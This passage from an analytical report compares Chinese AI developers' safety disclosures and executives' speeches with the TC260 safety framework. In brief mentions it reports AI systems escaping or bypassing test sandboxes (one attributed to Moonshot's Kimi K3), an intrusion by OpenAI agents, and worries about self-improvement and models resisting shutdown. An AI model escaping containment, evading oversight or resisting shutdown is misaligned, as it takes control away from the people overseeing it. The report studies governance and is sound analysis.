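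A more serious weakness is that the reviewers had little evidence. The index gives Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word. It says that each company's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than the company's own leadership, and that leaving safety entirely to government guidance is "complete passivity". The criticism may be right, but identical advice to three quite different companies suggests that the reviewers were judging conditions in China more than any one firm. The institute itself admits that it is often impossible to tell poor transparency from poor safety using public evidence.

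### Testing that the public does not see

The usual reply to this criticism is that Chinese developers answer to the state, not to the public. They must pass a security assessment before releasing a public service, and penalties under China's national rules can include suspension of a service and fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. The Future of Life Institute writes that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because regulators' expectations differ, and that it is not obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow a government's draft standards.

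Zhipu's regulator-only policy and DeepSeek's unpublished tests both fit this account. The CAC has also had models tested but did not name them. DeepSeek may therefore have tested whether V4 would explain how to make a nerve agent, even if its row in a table is empty.

The reply is more convincing for harmful content than for weapons or loss of control. Zhang and colleagues found that current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or recommended standard that explicitly addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them.

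A draft standard in Shanghai lists dangerous capabilities of large models, including help with biological or chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and self-improvement. Its later article on evaluation, however, covers only cyberattacks, such as malicious code, phishing emails and password cracking. A company that followed the draft exactly would test for only one of the risks TC260 has raised. The mandatory standard on agents that China is now drafting could close part of this gap.

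State rules don't prevent disclosure, since Zhipu answered the institute's survey and gave the size of its safety staff. The three companies also signed the AIIA's promise to disclose their models' risks. Lack of disclosure also occurs outside China. Mistral, which files nothing with the CAC, reported no tests in any of the five categories in the first table and has no framework. A company with fewer resources than OpenAI or Google may decide that such tests cost too much, wherever it is based.

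Even if the state tests for extreme risks, many users cannot see the results. A hospital in Brazil or a programmer in Germany can download and run a Chinese model without involving a Chinese regulator, and has only the developer's documents to judge it by. The World Internet Conference report, to which staff from Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax contributed, calls for safety evaluations whose evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". Those users cannot compare or review evidence filed confidentially with a Chinese regulator.

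## Speeches and interviews by company executives

Between November 2024 and November 2026, ten leaders and senior researchers at seven Chinese AI companies talked about the future of AI. In their quoted remarks, none of them named the TC260 framework or used its distinctive phrases. Zhipu's chief executive and its founder discussed the control of very capable AI, but the terms they used probably came from foreign research and Chinese law. The others mostly talked about jobs, chips, cybersecurity or growth.

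This is a small sample. Company speeches at the three Cybersecurity Weeks and the World AI Conference still need checking, as do the remarks of Robin Li of Baidu and the heads of Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance. Executives would have had the best reason to praise the framework at the Cybersecurity Weeks.

### 360's founder before and after version 1.0

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, is the easiest speaker to compare over time because he was giving interviews on AI security before version 1.0. In March 2024 he planned to propose AI security rules at the annual meeting of China's political advisory body, of which he is a member. He saw significant dangers in the technology, its content and its ethics, according to China Daily's *Adviser urges focus on AI security*.

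Zhou divided the subject differently in an interview with China Daily (2024) on 31 July. He said that large language models have inherent security risks and that malicious actors may misuse AI to develop attack software and phishing websites. Less than six weeks later, TC260 published the framework, which divides risks into inherent and application risks and includes an item on attackers who use AI to write malicious code and send phishing emails. Because the interview came first, the similarity is not evidence that Zhou took his classification from the published framework.

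Before the framework was released, companies discussed the security and controllability of AI at the 2023 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to Tsinghua University's *Industry experts call for AI governance, cooperation* (2023). In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found "mounting evidence" in Chinese research papers, public statements and government documents that China shared Western scientists' concern about catastrophic risks.

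Zhou was in Wuzhen again in November 2024, about ten weeks after version 1.0. The conference had just elected him to chair its new AI committee, which works on standards and international governance. His advice, as reported in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路* (任 and 杨, 2024), was about industry, although his new role gave him a good opportunity to bring up the framework. Zhou said China still faced limits on chips and data, and should fit specialised models to particular uses instead of only building ever larger ones.

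Zhou Hongyi raised security again in an interview with the state broadcaster CGTN, probably in March 2025. "We need to pay attention to the issue of artificial intelligence security," he said, according to CEOInterviews' *Zhou Hongyi on AI safety*, and he suggested that the country use a "security model" to prevent potential risks. 360 sells this kind of guardrail, so the suggestion also suited its business.

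### Jobs in Wuzhen, chips in Beijing

DeepSeek rarely sends anyone to speak in public. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, the senior researcher Chen Deli spoke in place of the founder, Liang Wenfeng. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) summarises Chen's forecast. For three to five years, people and AI would enjoy a "honeymoon period". In five to ten years, AI would begin to replace some jobs, and technology companies should be "whistle-blowers" and tell society which jobs and skills are at risk. In ten to twenty years, replacing human labour might destabilise the social order, and companies would have to act as "guardians" of human safety.

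Eight weeks earlier, TC260 had written in version 2.0 that labour was losing value as a factor of production. Chen similarly doubted that AI would create enough new jobs to make up for those it replaced. But unemployment is one of the most common worries about AI worldwide, and he used none of TC260's terms. He also said that AI could become an independent subject of intelligence and might surpass human intellect. He then turned to unemployment rather than to AI competing with people for control, as TC260 does.

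Judging by Mint's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*, the AGI-Next summit, which Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing on 10 January 2026, was mostly about competition. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said the gap with the US "may actually be widening". Speakers blamed limited resources and US export controls. TC260's framework lists cut-off chip supplies among its inherent risks, but Chinese developers would have known about export controls without it.

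When Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at Tencent, talked about risk at this event, he meant the risk that research might fail rather than the risks of AI. He said that people in China prefer "safer problems" and that too few are willing to take very risky bets, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). ChinaTalk translated only about half of a 40-page transcript, so Yao, Lin or Moonshot's Yang Zhilin may have talked about AI safety in the other half.

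Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, promised in July 2026 to take no salary until the company achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026). MiniMax's shares were falling steeply at the time, so the promise was probably meant for investors.

### Zhipu: a proposed ban and a plan for superintelligence

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, took the strongest public position on loss of control of anyone in the sample. In October 2025 he signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. He was the only chief executive to sign among the eight developers compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025).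 Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of their corporate leaders had, and nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed.

Zhang signed the text about a month after TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in version 2.0. This doesn't count as taking up the framework, because the text was written for an international audience and had no link to TC260. In Seoul in May 2024, before version 1.0, he had also spoken about aligning AI with human values.

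In a letter on 11 July 2026, nine months after Zhang signed, Tang Jie told Zhipu's staff that the company would put AGI ahead of short-term profit. He named four areas of research, which The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* lists as long tasks, autonomous agents, self-training and "ultimate security governance". The last means safety constraints that grow with the model's abilities.

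OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* reports that Tang wanted to abandon safety patches attached from outside and write human ethics, social norms and national laws into the model's value function, which determines what it aims for. He also announced spending on the order of ten billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) on mechanistic interpretability, research that examines a model's inner workings to explain its behaviour. Opaque reasoning has been on TC260's list since version 1.0, so Tang could have cited the framework as a reason for the spending, but OhmyNews does not report that he did.

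Tang wanted AI to serve human welfare and be loyal to national law. This emphasis on law is closer to China's binding rules on generative AI than to TC260's fear of AI seizing control, since a model could follow every rule on content and still resist a shutdown. The OhmyNews columnist argues that retraining could not remove values built in this deeply, but this has not been shown. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and modify, and TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can remove an open model's safeguards.

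#### TC260's dangers as Tang's milestones

Tang's letter presents three developments as progress: agents that allocate resources by themselves, a huge number of AI copies that share what they learn, and AI that begins to learn what self-awareness is. A keyword search could easily produce a false match with version 1.0's sentence on uncontrollable AI, whose first three elements are resources, replication and self-awareness. By copies, Tang meant more running copies of a model, for which he cited a Google DeepMind paper. That need not mean that AI replicates itself against its operators' wishes.

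Tang also planned to let a system rebuild its own code inside a safety sandbox. TC260 had recommended sandboxes in version 1.0, but two months after the letter, TC260 cited a model that had escaped its test environment. Tang wanted to build a model that searches continuously for software vulnerabilities. Such a model could help defenders repair their systems, but TC260 fears that attackers will use the same ability.

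Tang was less worried about open models than TC260, which had warned in version 2.0 that they make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. He wrote that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not technological barriers, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. Tang had a commercial reason to defend openness, as Reuters had just reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to advanced open models. His view soon got some practical support. Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, used GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion by OpenAI agents that July, after more restricted American models had proved less useful, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia.

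*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November, Tang was also calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI that could create new risks for human oversight. TC260 had raised the same concern in version 3.0 seven weeks earlier. This is the closest match in content between an executive's remarks and the framework, but self-improvement was already central to the international debate, and Tang had been writing about it since July.

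In a speech in Changsha on 9 November 2026, Zhang again listed safety governance (安全治理) as the last of four tasks. He proposed advancing superintelligence and "super-alignment" (超级对齐) together, and writing ethics and law into the model's value function, according to Rednet (红网). OpenAI had used the name "super-alignment" for a research programme in 2023. Zhang's proposal to pursue superintelligence is hard to reconcile with the ban he had supported a year earlier.

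The keyword of Zhang's speech was "trustworthy" (可信), which also appears in TC260's principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Zhang used the word mainly to describe technology that China controls itself, such as Zhipu's own code running on domestic chips.

### Reactions to the American calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly supported him. The debate had begun in July, when more than 1,100 employees of major AI companies asked the US government to help "pace" the industry. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) found no sign at the time that Beijing wanted to slow down.

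So far, no Chinese company leader is known to have replied directly, though several spoke in the following weeks. On 22 September, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's Apsara conference that the Qwen team planned a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, up to about four times as many as its current flagship, in pursuit of superintelligence. He also reported "meaningful" progress on models that improve themselves with limited human involvement. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) mentions no comment by Wu on safety.

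In a press release, Alibaba (2026) said that Qwen3.8-Max completed 33 cycles of experiments and corrections during a month of fully automated runs, and that its score on an index of model capability rose from 40 to 45. Eight days before the conference, TC260 had named this kind of self-improvement as a concern in version 3.0. Alibaba, which had helped write version 2.0, presented the process as a selling point.

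Apsara takes place every year, and Alibaba must have planned its new chip and larger models well before 12 September, so it would be a mistake to read Wu's speech as a rejection of Amodei's proposal. *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans* (2026), an Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle, set the announcements beside the American warnings, but the comparison was the reporter's.

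Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, spoke in Turin in early October. According to Báo Mới's *5 năm nữa, AI sẽ phổ biến như Internet ngày nay* (2026), he concentrated on Alibaba's strategy and AI's uses in business, and compared open AI models to a leading university that opens its doors to the world and gives scholarships. Moonshot had an even more direct reason to discuss control after its Kimi K3 bypassed a British test sandbox in August, but the company did not respond when Reuters asked about the incident.

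#### Officials, newspapers and academics

The sharp replies came from the state. A China Daily editorial called the American proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering", according to Channel NewsAsia. The state newspaper Global Times also used the framework's vocabulary against the proposal, arguing that leaving China out of AI innovation would increase "risks of loss of control". *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), a longer Global Times article, drew on interviews with Chinese technology analysts and accused the American companies of trying to protect their market position. Chinese executives may agree, but that view can't be attributed to them without a statement of their own. The editorials also gave them a reason to keep quiet, since supporting Amodei would have meant contradicting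 state media.

*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports on a forum in Hong Kong. The "leaders" in the headline do not run AI companies. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, played down loss of control most clearly, calling AI an engineering system built by humans, not an uncontrollable natural force.

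Gao accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. His position is closer than any of the executives' statements to version 3.0's item on behaviour that departs from expectations.

### The remarks compared with the framework

None of the remarks in the table qualifies for any of the four grades of uptake. The last column gives the closest passage in the framework, which may not be the speaker's source.

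| Speaker | Occasion | Reported words or act | Main concern | Nearest passage in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | Wuzhen, November 2024 | AI as an "engine" (引擎) of industrial revolution | Chips and data | Supply cut-offs |
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | CGTN, probably March 2025 | "prevent potential risks" | AI security | Too general to match |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | International statement, October 2025 | Signature | Uncontrolled superintelligence | Principle on loss of control |
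| Chen Deli, DeepSeek | Wuzhen, November 2025 | "guardians" | Jobs and social order | Derivative risks |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu; Justin Lin, Alibaba; Yao Shunyu, Tencent; Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | AGI-Next, January 2026 | "the gap may actually be widening" (Tang) | Competition and chips | Supply cut-offs |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | July 2026 | No salary until AGI | None reported | None |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Staff letter, 11 July 2026 | "Anything short of the summit is failure" | Values and law inside the model | Value alignment |
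| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Apsara, 22 September 2026 | "meaningful" progress in self-improvement | None reported | Recursive self-improvement, as a danger |
| Joe Tsai, Alibaba | Turin, October 2026 | Open models compared to a university | Access and productivity | Support for open source |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Reported 2 November 2026 | Self-improvement creates new risks (paraphrase) | Human oversight | Recursive self-improvement |
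| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Changsha, 9 November 2026 | "super-alignment" (超级对齐) | Ethics and law inside the model | Value alignment |

Journalists choose which of an executive's words to print, and business reporters are more interested in a new chip than in remarks about standards. An executive could have praised the framework at length without the English-language press reporting it. Reporters can also leave unclear who said what. *AI roadmap key to staving off challenges* (Ma, 2025) attributes a call for "secure innovation" at a Beijing security conference to experts and executives as a group, and the first person it names represents a business federation.

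MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, compiled Chinese statements of concern in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The list quotes officials and scholars but no company leader. It also omits Zhang's signature, an important example of what it was meant to collect.

The Standard translates a phrase in Tang's letter as "security governance", but it could equally be "safety governance", as Zhang's later use of 安全治理, which can mean either, suggests. OhmyNews calls Tang the chief executive in its headline, but Zhang holds that post, so readers could wrongly attribute Tang's plans to Zhang, who signed the call for a ban.

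Xi Jinping used some of the framework's terms in July 2026, so an executive who has used them since then may be repeating him rather than drawing on the framework. At the World AI Conference on 17 July, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and prevent "abuses and malicious use", in the translation quoted by MIRI. He also asked the authorities to watch intrinsic and derivative risks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An executive's use of version 2.0's warning that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources and replicate itself, would be better evidence of the framework's influence. None of the quoted remarks contains that sequence.
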